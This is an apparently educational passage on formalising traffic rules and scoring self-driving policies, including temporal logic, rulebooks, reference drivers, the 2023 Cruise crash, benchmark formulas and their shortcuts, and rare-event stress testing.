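Many traffic rules depend on the order and timing of events. A car must stop before it crosses a line, for example, or signal before it turns. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common notation for such rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that scores several objectives, gives the standard definitions. The simplest STL statement is that some measured quantity is at least zero at a given moment. Engineers join these statements with "not", "and" and "until". They derive two often-used operators from "until". G (globally) means that a statement holds throughout an interval, and F (eventually) means that it holds at some moment in the interval.

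Let g(t) be the gap to the car in front, and suppose for simplicity that the safe gap stays fixed at 43 m. The rule "keep a safe distance for four seconds" is then

G[0,4] (g(t) − 43 ≥ 0)

A recorded drive either satisfies this or doesn't. Engineers usually also compute a robustness value, which measures by how much. For a simple statement it is the quantity itself, here the gap minus 43. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the lowest value in its interval and F takes the highest. Here is a short invented drive, with one reading per second:

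| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 47 | 44 | 41 | 42 | 45 |
| Gap − 43 (m) | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The lowest margin is −2 m, so the robustness value is −2 m. The car broke the rule and was 2 m too close at the worst moment.

A more lenient rule might give the driver two seconds to restore the gap:

G[0,2] F[0,2] (g(t) − 43 ≥ 0)

From each of the first three readings, the car now needs a safe gap at some point in the following two seconds. The highest margins in those three windows are 4, 1 and 2, and the lowest of these is 1. The same drive therefore passes, with 1 m to spare. (The outer interval stops at 2 because the rule looks two seconds ahead and the recording ends at 4.)

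A positive robustness value means that the drive meets the rule. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also treats the value as something a controller can optimise, so a car can try to meet the rule with a margin. But the value doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts. A car that is 2 m too close for an instant gets the same score as one that stays 2 m too close for a minute. And if a rule combines a gap in metres with a speed in metres per second, "and" takes the smaller number despite the different units. An engineer who rescales one of them can therefore change which requirement determines the score, which reintroduces something very like a weight.

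Writing a rule in STL also forces engineers to remove vague words. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) uses the example "never cause a collision in traffic". STL has no definition of "cause", which depends on who is liable, so the rule may have to become "never be in a collision". A parked car would break that version if a lorry ran into it. RSS can help because it defines when a driver has responded properly, and researchers have encoded RSS in STL.

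### Ranking the rules

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a method for such cases that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues used on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv. In a rulebook, each rule assigns a violation score to a whole outcome, including what other road users do, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time the car spends above 45 km/h. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to their bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

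The rules are ranked by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way around it crosses a double solid line. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying on its side of the line, so the car crosses the line.

The order doesn't have to be complete. In another of their examples, a car has four ways to deal with an obstacle:

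| Path | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind it | yes | no | yes |
| b: squeeze past | no | no | yes |
| c: go around it | no | yes | no |
| d: take a longer way around | no | yes | no |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path lowest. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, the car takes path b. If keeping clear ranks higher, it takes c. If neither ranks above the other, the rulebook doesn't set an order between b and c, and the developer may choose either. A regulator could therefore fix only the priorities that matter for safety and leave the rest to manufacturers or local custom.

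Censi and colleagues prove that developers can add a priority between two rules, or a new rule below all the others, without reversing any preference the rulebook already had. Developers can therefore start with an international rulebook and add local rules for each country. They may also merge two rules of equal rank, for instance into a weighted sum, but they can't use weights to trade a rule against one ranked above it.

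A strict order causes problems because the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the clearance rule measured distance without limit, a car might cross a lane line to gain a millimetre. Censi and colleagues avoid this by setting a threshold beyond which extra clearance doesn't improve the score. Risk raises the same problem, because a moving car always has some chance of crashing. If a top-ranked rule scores the expected harm from collisions, a parked car scores better than any moving one. Someone then has to decide how small a risk can count as zero, which is similar to the earlier question of how many kilometres per crash a reward should be designed to accept.

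Ranking by blame is more controversial. In one example from Censi and colleagues, the car can hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but the same ranking would also make the car choose a violent crash that is someone else's fault over a light scrape that is its own, unless a rule about harm ranks higher.

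### Traffic law in formal logic

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks STL rules by importance, as a fully ranked rulebook does. The planner first compares paths on the most important rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. The paper cites earlier temporal-logic versions of the rules for interstates (2020), ships (2021) and intersections (2022).

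Traffic law often depends on what has already happened, such as who reached a junction first. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) therefore includes a "since" operator alongside "until". With "since", a rule can express that a car has stood still since it reached the line. The method repairs a planned path that breaks a traffic rule instead of discarding it. It uses a solver that searches for a way to satisfy logical and numerical conditions together, and a calculation of which positions the car can still reach.

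A formula can specify exactly how a computer applies a law, but the engineer must first choose one reading of the law. Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver who approaches a pedestrian in a crosswalk to exercise due care and to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. "Never accelerate while a pedestrian is in the crosswalk ahead" is easy to write in STL but stricter than the statute. To allow any other suitable action, the engineer would have to list the suitable actions, which the statute doesn't do.

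### Comparing the car with a good driver

People who write rules for safe driving have to anticipate what might go wrong. The alternative is to use a reference driver, a model of how a competent person would react in the same situation as the car. The developer then has to show that the car does at least as well as this model.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a model human driver for hazards like a car cutting in. The automated system should avoid any collision that the model driver could have avoided. This "competent and careful" driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 m before the brakes come on.

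Waymo's reference driver is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"). This standard is demanding in one respect, because real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark. NIEON's response time comes from data on people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. This time increases linearly with the ramp-up time, which is roughly how long the situation takes to become clearly dangerous. People respond faster to a car that suddenly pulls out than to one that gradually drifts across.

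Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the intercept of that line, which is similar to choosing a faster percentile of human drivers. Suppose the response time is 0.6 s plus half the ramp-up time (invented numbers). For a hazard that takes 1 s to develop, NIEON responds after 1.1 s. Lowering the intercept to 0.4 s reduces the response time to 0.9 s, so at 20 m/s the model driver starts braking 4 m earlier. Like the braking values in RSS, the intercept is a choice about how much risk is acceptable.

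Waymo also compared NIEON with its own system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Both took the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. In the results Waymo published in 2022, NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. If the simulations are accurate, this is good evidence that Waymo's system can react better than an attentive person in those crashes. It doesn't measure how often the system would cause a crash in ordinary traffic, and Waymo ran the comparison itself.

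### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran over her. The car stopped briefly, then pulled forward and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the causes of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines, though parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

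Before anyone was hurt, the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian spent in the crosswalk in front of it, because it predicted that she would be out of the way. That is an average acceleration of about 1.4 m/s², so the robustness value under the strict formula "never accelerate" would be −1.4 m/s² or worse. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with the California law on crosswalks, although the pedestrian did leave the lane in time, as the car had predicted.

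She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise system predicted paths for her and for the Nissan and checked each against its own plan, but it did not check whether she and the Nissan might collide. RSS also checks the car against one road user at a time, so it would not have flagged that collision either.

Exponent used a reference driver to judge whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. It allowed a person 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Cruise car reached her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

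That standard is lenient for a computer, which can react much faster than a person. By Exponent's own calculation, the car would have missed her if it had commanded braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car was then about 6.55 m from the point of impact, and it commanded braking half a second later. Koopman objects that the report's standard of comparison keeps changing, from a highly capable robot to an immature one to a reasonable person.

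After the impact, the car did worse than an alert human driver would have. Exponent accepts that such a driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without looking. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later.

Cruise had programmed different responses to different collisions. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side collision, it was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. The car's estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong, so it classified the impact as a side collision and selected the pull-over response. It was already in the outermost lane, but its software placed it in a different lane because a lane edge on its map was mislabelled.

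The wrong position affected the software's response to the collision. The system also failed to recognise her as a person, classifying her only intermittently in the last seconds, but Exponent rules this out as a cause of the dragging because, after a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian.

A better rule about collisions would not have helped if it had relied on the same position estimate. RSS already forbids a car that has stopped too close to someone from starting to move, which was the right rule for this situation, but the planner could not apply it because it had no pedestrian at that position. Similarly, an STL monitor running on the car's own estimates could report that the car had kept a safe distance when the same formula applied to the true positions would show a violation. Engineers can run the formula on the true positions in a simulator,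 but on the road the car has only its estimates.

A different safeguard ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement and one wheel slipped, which the car detected as a fault in its own motion, so it stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that without the fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m). One of its cameras had her lower legs in view the whole time.

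Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. NHTSA, the American vehicle-safety regulator, quotes the company as describing a defect that might make a car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. The recall notice lists a software update as the remedy.

Koopman recommends a rule that depends less on the car's own judgement. After a collision, the car should stay still until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, and has given remote staff time to look. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. Waiting for them would sometimes leave a robotaxi blocking traffic, which had already drawn Cruise a lot of criticism in San Francisco, but Koopman thinks a short wait is worth it after a crash.

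## Scoring a driving policy in simulated traffic

In simulation, researchers can score what the car actually did, regardless of what its software perceived. They compare policies by running each one through hundreds or thousands of scenarios and reducing the results to a benchmark score. That score depends on the policy, but also on how the other cars behave and how the researchers combine their measurements.

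### One test from start to finish

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduced BehaviorBench, a benchmark with a fairly short scoring formula. Its scenarios come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The researchers gave each recording an interactivity score, which rises with factors such as the number of road users whose paths cross the car's path and the time the car spends less than three seconds from a collision. The 1,000 highest-scoring recordings form one test set, Interactive1k, and 1,000 recordings drawn at random form another, Random1k.

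At the start of a test, the simulator puts every road user where it was in the recording. The policy under test controls one car and has a goal to reach. A traffic agent controls the other cars, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. Ten times a second, the policy receives the state of its own car, the 31 nearest road users and 128 pieces of road, but no camera images, and it outputs an acceleration and a steering command. The drive ends when the car reaches its goal, hits another road user or leaves the road. BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so its scores don't reflect whether a policy would obey them.

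### Who controls the other cars?

The simplest traffic agents replay a recording and don't react to the car being tested. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark that draws on 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

nuPlan offers this kind of log replay, and also traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another car:

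dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, a its maximum acceleration and s the gap to the car in front. The exponent δ is usually 4. In the standard version of the model, the desired gap s\* is

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the minimum gap, T the time the driver likes to stay behind the car in front, Δv the speed at which the gap is closing, and b a braking rate. BehaviorBench sets v₀ to 15 m/s, s₀ to 1 m, T to 1.5 s, a to 1 m/s² and b to 2 m/s².

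An IDM car is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind another car at the same speed. Its desired gap is 1 + 15 = 16 m, and its acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 0.64 = 0.16 m/s², so it speeds up gently. If the tested car cuts in 10 m ahead at the same speed, the last term grows from 0.64 to 2.56 and the IDM car brakes at about 1.8 m/s².

IDM cars follow the centre of their lane and react to whatever is in front of them, but they don't overtake or force their way in. In nuPlan, IDM controls only vehicles. Karnchanachari and colleagues replay the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour they consider too uncooperative to model easily.

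Learned traffic agents are a third option. SMART, a network trained on recorded human driving, predicts the next movement of all the cars in the scene together at each step, drawing from a stock of half-second movements. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests planners in nuPlan with all three kinds of traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with a different learned model and reports that this makes the advantages of learned planners easier to see.

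BehaviorBench can simulate traffic using replay, IDM, SMART or copies of a policy trained by self-play. It also includes aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, all controlled by one network that takes different reward weights as input for each style.

### From sub-scores to one number

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the penalty as

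P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j. The coefficient cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian on the way scores 100 × 1/2 = 50. A car that drives the first half perfectly and then stops for good also scores 50.

The penalty was harsher before March 2025, because it shrank exponentially with each infraction. CARLA reports that entrants had learned to end their drives early, since driving on risked losing more than it could gain. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe a penalty of this kind in Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA, where each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. Suppose a policy hits another vehicle at the end of every fifth of its route:

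| Route completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, × 0.6 per collision | 12.0 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Score, Leaderboard 2.1 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 |

This policy's score falls past 40% of the route with the multiplying penalty but keeps rising with the new formula, so stopping early no longer gives it a higher score.

nuPlan combines two kinds of sub-score. Four of them are multipliers: causing no collision, staying on the drivable area, making progress and driving in the right direction. Failing to make progress, for instance, brings the whole score to 0. The others go into a weighted average, in which time to collision and progress along the route each have a weight of 5, obeying the speed limit 4 and comfort 2.

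*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark of that name for policies that use cameras and lidar. The policy receives the sensor data for one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds, while the other road users replay their recorded movements. The score for one scene is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. TTC is based on time to collision, C is based on comfort, and EP compares the car's progress with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. A car that starts at rest and never moves can still score 7/12, or 58 out of 100, because only EP is 0. *ReactDrive* (2026) still uses the same weights.

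*S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged sub-scores into this formula. If a policy is tested in two scenes and crashes in one and leaves the road in the other, it scores 0 in both. But its average NC and DAC are both 0.5, so applying the formula to the averages would give a score of up to 25.

### The BehaviorBench formula with numbers

BehaviorBench gives each drive the score

(1 − A)(1 − R) × G × (0.2·S₁ + 0.5·S₂ + 0.3·S₃)

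where A is 1 if the car causes a collision, R is 1 if it leaves the road and G is 1 if it reaches its goal. Otherwise they are 0. The three quality scores run from 0 to 1:

- S₁ is comfort. At each step the car can commit up to three violations: accelerating or braking at more than 3 m/s², exceeding the same limit sideways, or changing its acceleration by more than 5 m/s³. S₁ is 1 minus the share of possible violations that it commits.
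- S₂ is the share of steps in which the car points within 15 degrees of the lane's direction.
- S₃ is 1 minus the car's average distance from the lane centre divided by 2 m, with a minimum of 0.

In an invented drive of 9 seconds, or 90 steps, the car commits 27 of 270 possible comfort violations, so S₁ is 0.9. It points along the lane in 81 of the 90 steps, so S₂ is also 0.9. It is 0.5 m from the centre on average, so S₃ is 0.75. If it reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision, it scores 0.18 + 0.45 + 0.225 = 0.855, or 85.5 out of 100.

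The same car scores 0 if it causes a crash just before the goal or if it waits safely behind a stopped lorry until the time runs out. Equal scores are an improvement on most of the published rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, which ranked the crash above the parked car, but hardly anyone would call the two drives equally bad.

The tie affects the rankings. Among replayed cars on Interactive1k, the self-play planner causes a collision in 21.2% of scenarios and scores 38.8. PDM-Closed, a cautious rule-based planner, causes a collision in only 3.1% but scores 20.6, because it reaches its goal in about a fifth of scenarios, compared with nearly two thirds for the self-play planner. Anyone who cares mainly about crashes would rank PDM-Closed higher, but needs the collision rates to do so.

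The benchmarks treat crashes and standing still quite differently:

| Drive | CARLA 2.1 | nuPlan | NAVSIM | BehaviorBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes one collision with a moving car, otherwise perfect | 58.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never moves and hits nothing | 0 | 0 | up to 58 | 0 |

BehaviorBench counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault. The car is not at fault if it is standing still, or if someone runs into it from behind while it stays in its lane. It is at fault if it drives into a stopped car or one ahead of it, or if it touches a pedestrian or cyclist in any way. In a side-on collision with another vehicle, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes.

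Replayed traffic can't brake for the tested car, so the benchmark needs some rule for excusing collisions, but its rule for side-on collisions is lenient. If the tested car pulls out of a side road into another car's path and is hit in the door, the rule would usually not count it as at fault. Any collision ends the drive under the benchmark's protocol, so the tested car still scores 0 for missing its goal, but the crash isn't counted in its collision rate.

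### Fifteen proposals and a collision check

PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with a simple method. It assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction for four seconds. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to generate 15 ways of following the lane at different target speeds, scores each for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and drives the best one, but it can't change lanes.

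On Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, Distelzweig and colleagues report a score of 92.1 for PDM-Closed among IDM cars. DiffusionPlanner, which learned by imitation, scores 82.8, and their self-play planner scores 67.2. They also place PDM-Closed clearly above several other learned planners, including CaRL. However, the gap to CaRL is small in the results of Jaeger and colleagues, who report 90.6 for CaRL among IDM cars and just over 92 for PDM-Closed.

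PDM-Closed has an advantage in this test because it chooses its path using a function that, according to *NAVSIM*, is close to nuPlan's own closed-loop score. Even with that advantage, it couldn't score 92 if many scenarios required a lane change or a negotiation with another driver, so Val14 provides little evidence about either skill.

On interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed scenarios that are harder than those in Val14, PDM-Closed drops to 41.7 and the self-play planner scores 42.1. A difference of 0.4 points over 80 scenarios is too small to show which planner is better, although Distelzweig and colleagues count it as a win for self-play. The result on their own Interactive1k is much clearer.

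### The same planner among different drivers

These are the scores on Interactive1k for five planners in four kinds of traffic. The hybrid combines PDM-Closed and the self-play policy.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
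| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| Hybrid | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 41.7 |

The self-play planner scores 59.5 among copies of the opponents it trained with, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 among replayed cars. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it has overfitted to those training opponents.

The self-play planner scores about 13 points lower among IDM cars than among the self-play cars it trained with. This doesn't establish that its training caused the drop, because IDM traffic may simply be harder. The IDM, PDM-Closed and SMART planners never trained with self-play cars, yet each also scores 5 to 6 points lower among IDM cars. The self-play planner loses more points but started from a higher score. Its loss is 22% of its original score, compared with 17% to 27% for the other three.

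The collision rates are better evidence. Distelzweig and colleagues saved versions of the self-play policy throughout its training and tested each one in both kinds of traffic. The policy caused almost no collisions among its own copies at any stage. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars, and that rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of experience. A policy trained with a more detailed reward showed the same pattern with a wider gap.

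The hybrid planner's results show that most of the self-play planner's collisions among IDM cars weren't forced by the traffic. The hybrid drives like PDM-Closed whenever at least one of the 15 proposals is acceptable. Otherwise it takes the self-play policy's eight most likely actions, simulates each for a second and picks the best. Among IDM cars, it causes a collision in 0.5% of scenarios, compared with 4.0% for the self-play planner. It reaches its goal less often, in 66.7% of scenarios compared with 80.2%, but it still drives enough for the comparison to hold.

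In replayed traffic, by contrast, the hybrid causes collisions in 14.6% of scenarios, not far below the self-play planner's 21.2%. Much of the fall from 59.5 to 38.8 therefore probably occurs because the replayed cars can't react to anyone, rather than because of overfitting.

Cautious traffic can be harder for a planner than aggressive traffic. The self-play planner scores 58.4 among aggressive drivers and 44.3 among cautious ones, and PDM-Closed scores 34.0 and 16.5 respectively. Hesitant drivers get in the way, and a planner that never changes lanes gets stuck behind them.

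On Random1k, where most scenarios are routine, PDM-Closed outscores the self-play planner 63.7 to 58.8 in traffic made up of IDM cars. The ranking thus depends on the choice of scenarios as well as the traffic. Varying the reward during training, as Gigaflow does, is one way to expose a self-play policy to a wider range of drivers.

### Why open-loop scores mislead

All these results come from closed-loop tests, which take a lot of computing when the simulator must also generate camera images. Many researchers have therefore used open-loop tests, which usually measure displacement error (or L2 error), the average distance between the planned and recorded positions.

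A plan with a small displacement error can still be unsafe. Suppose the recorded driver moved 1 m left to pass a cyclist. A plan that goes straight and hits the cyclist is never more than 1 m from the recorded path. A plan that moves 4 m left, into an empty lane, is up to 3 m from that path and gets a worse score.

The measure also rewards policies for continuing whatever the car was already doing. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) tested a small network that received the car's own past motion but no camera or lidar data. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, the network's average displacement error was about 20% lower than that of methods that used perception, though those methods had lower collision rates. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a network could do well using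 only the car's current state, such as its speed.

*NAVSIM* reports that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios are simple straight driving. A network can predict without camera images that a car doing 10 m/s on a straight road will probably be about 30 m further on in three seconds. If the recorded driver has started to brake, the deceleration is a good hint that the car will soon stop, even without images to show what it is stopping for.

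Some researchers objected to giving up open-loop tests altogether. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that such tests are quick and still useful, and that the problem is the choice of test data and measures. NAVSIM changed both by replacing displacement error with the score described above and removing scenes in which a car could score over 80% by keeping its speed and direction. This filtering lowered that strategy's score from 79% to 22% and raised human drivers' score from 91% to 95%.

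NAVSIM's score is a better guide to closed-loop driving than displacement error. Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners that had been tested both in closed loop and on one of these two measures. Across seven planners, they found no significant relationship between displacement error and the driving score in CARLA (the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean a smaller error always went with a better score). Across eight planners, the rank correlation between NAVSIM's score and Bench2Drive's was 0.90. Both samples are small, and the planners differ in their sensors and training data.

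SafeDrive is the main exception, ranking third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, since it has the best safety sub-scores of the eight and, they argue, loses points for driving too slowly. Their data don't fit this explanation well, because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt make less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM but beat it on Bench2Drive. The comparison also uses a version of the Bench2Drive score that omits the penalty for slow driving.

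### Driving from memory

Newer benchmarks make it harder to score well using only data on the car's own motion. A network given only that data scores 66.4 on NAVSIM, while the best camera-based planners score almost 94. On Bench2Drive, the motion-only network from the 2023 nuScenes study completes no routes without an infraction.

Version 2 of NAVSIM adds a second stage, in which the policy plans from computer-generated views of places the car might have reached, and the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). *MomADv2* (2026) explains that the final score is the product of the scores on the original and generated views, so a policy has to do well on both.

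Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, looked for another shortcut by replacing the view of the scene in DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features can include the road layout and how busy the place tends to be, but not who is there now or whether the light is red. The planner still received the car's current motion and a navigation command.

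| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

On both versions of NAVSIM, the planner loses less than 3 points when it can't observe the traffic. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which it stopped at a crosswalk or a red light, and found that in most of them the car was already braking when the test began. The planner's memory of the crosswalk then led it to keep braking. It also drove more cautiously than the camera-based planner, and that caution is enough to avoid most collisions within four seconds.

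They also checked whether DrivoR had memorised the test locations. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, the camera-based planner's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Camera-based planners may well respond to traffic, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. But a planner can score 91 on NAVSIM without responding to traffic, so a high score there is weak evidence that it does.

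Bench2Drive is harder to drive from memory because the drives are much longer and every scenario starts with the car at a standstill, so the planner gets no clues from the car's initial motion. The memory-based planner still completes 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These include all five routes in which another car merges from a slip road, because slowing down at the merge every time is enough.

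A long closed-loop test isn't enough to clearly separate a camera-based planner from a memory-based one. In HUGSIM, where drives last up to 56 seconds, the memory-based planner scores within about 4 points of the camera-based one, probably because the routes are mostly straight. RealEngine's drives are as short as NAVSIM's, but the gap there is 16 points in ordinary scenes and 26 when testers add extra road users around the car. The RealEngine results come from only 14 scenes and 21 safety tests. Löwens and colleagues still recommend that future benchmarks add such road users, so that a car has to respond to the traffic in front of it to pass.

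## Searching for failures and estimating their rate

A benchmark of a thousand scenarios can rank policies, but it can't show that a policy kills fewer people than human drivers do, because fatal crashes are too rare to appear in a test of that size. Developers can also drive for years on real roads without learning much about fatal crashes.

### How far must a car drive without a death?

Suppose a fleet causes λ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the fleet's chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−λn). A developer with a clean record can rule out a death rate of λ or higher with 95% confidence once a fleet with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of the same record:

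e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln(1/0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of bound to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Since ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, the required distance is 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it.

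The minimum test is 275 million miles without a death, and even that shows only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles.

Less severe harms happen more often, so bounding their rates takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock give 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Waymo's fleet, with more than 200 million driverless miles by 2026, has driven well over both distances and is approaching the distance needed for deaths. But the bound assumes that the system stays the same throughout, so a software update partway through may mean starting the count again.

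Simulation is cheaper, but crashes in ordinary simulated traffic are rare too. To estimate a crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, a tester needs (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated a car that crashed 1.58 times in every 10 million drives of 400 metres. At that rate, 30 crashes take about 190 million drives, or 76 million km, for one version of the software on one stretch of motorway.

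### Finding a crash and measuring how often it happens

Testers therefore steer the simulation towards trouble, for one of two purposes. Falsification looks for any drive that ends in failure. Estimation measures the probability of failure in normal traffic. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) writes the probability as

p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

where X is a drive from the distribution of standard traffic P₀, f(X) might be the shortest time to collision during the drive, and γ is a safety threshold. For falsification, a tester needs only one X with f(X) ≤ γ. For estimation, the tester also needs P₀, a model of how often everything in traffic happens.

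Finding one crash disproves the claim that the car never crashes, and engineers can often fix the cause without knowing how common it is. But finding 500 crashes overnight doesn't show that the car is dangerous, since all 500 might involve something that happens once a century. A search can also find no crashes even if the car is unsafe.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method between the two, which looks for the most likely path to a failure. Engineers had already used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

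### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. A version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) drives the car and treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind. The search controls the pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors:

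1. The simulator puts the car and the pedestrian at their starting points.
2. The search picks six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and an error for each of the car's four measurements of her position and velocity.
3. The simulator moves the pedestrian and gives the car the faulty measurements, after some smoothing. The car then brakes or accelerates.
4. The simulator reports whether the car has hit her and how unusual the six numbers were.
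5. A reward function turns that report into a number, which the search uses to choose better next time.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until there is a collision or time runs out, and then the search starts again. The reward at each step is:

| Outcome of the step | Reward to the search |
|---|---|
| Collision | 0 |
| Time runs out with no collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance between car and pedestrian |
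| Neither | −ln(1 + M) |

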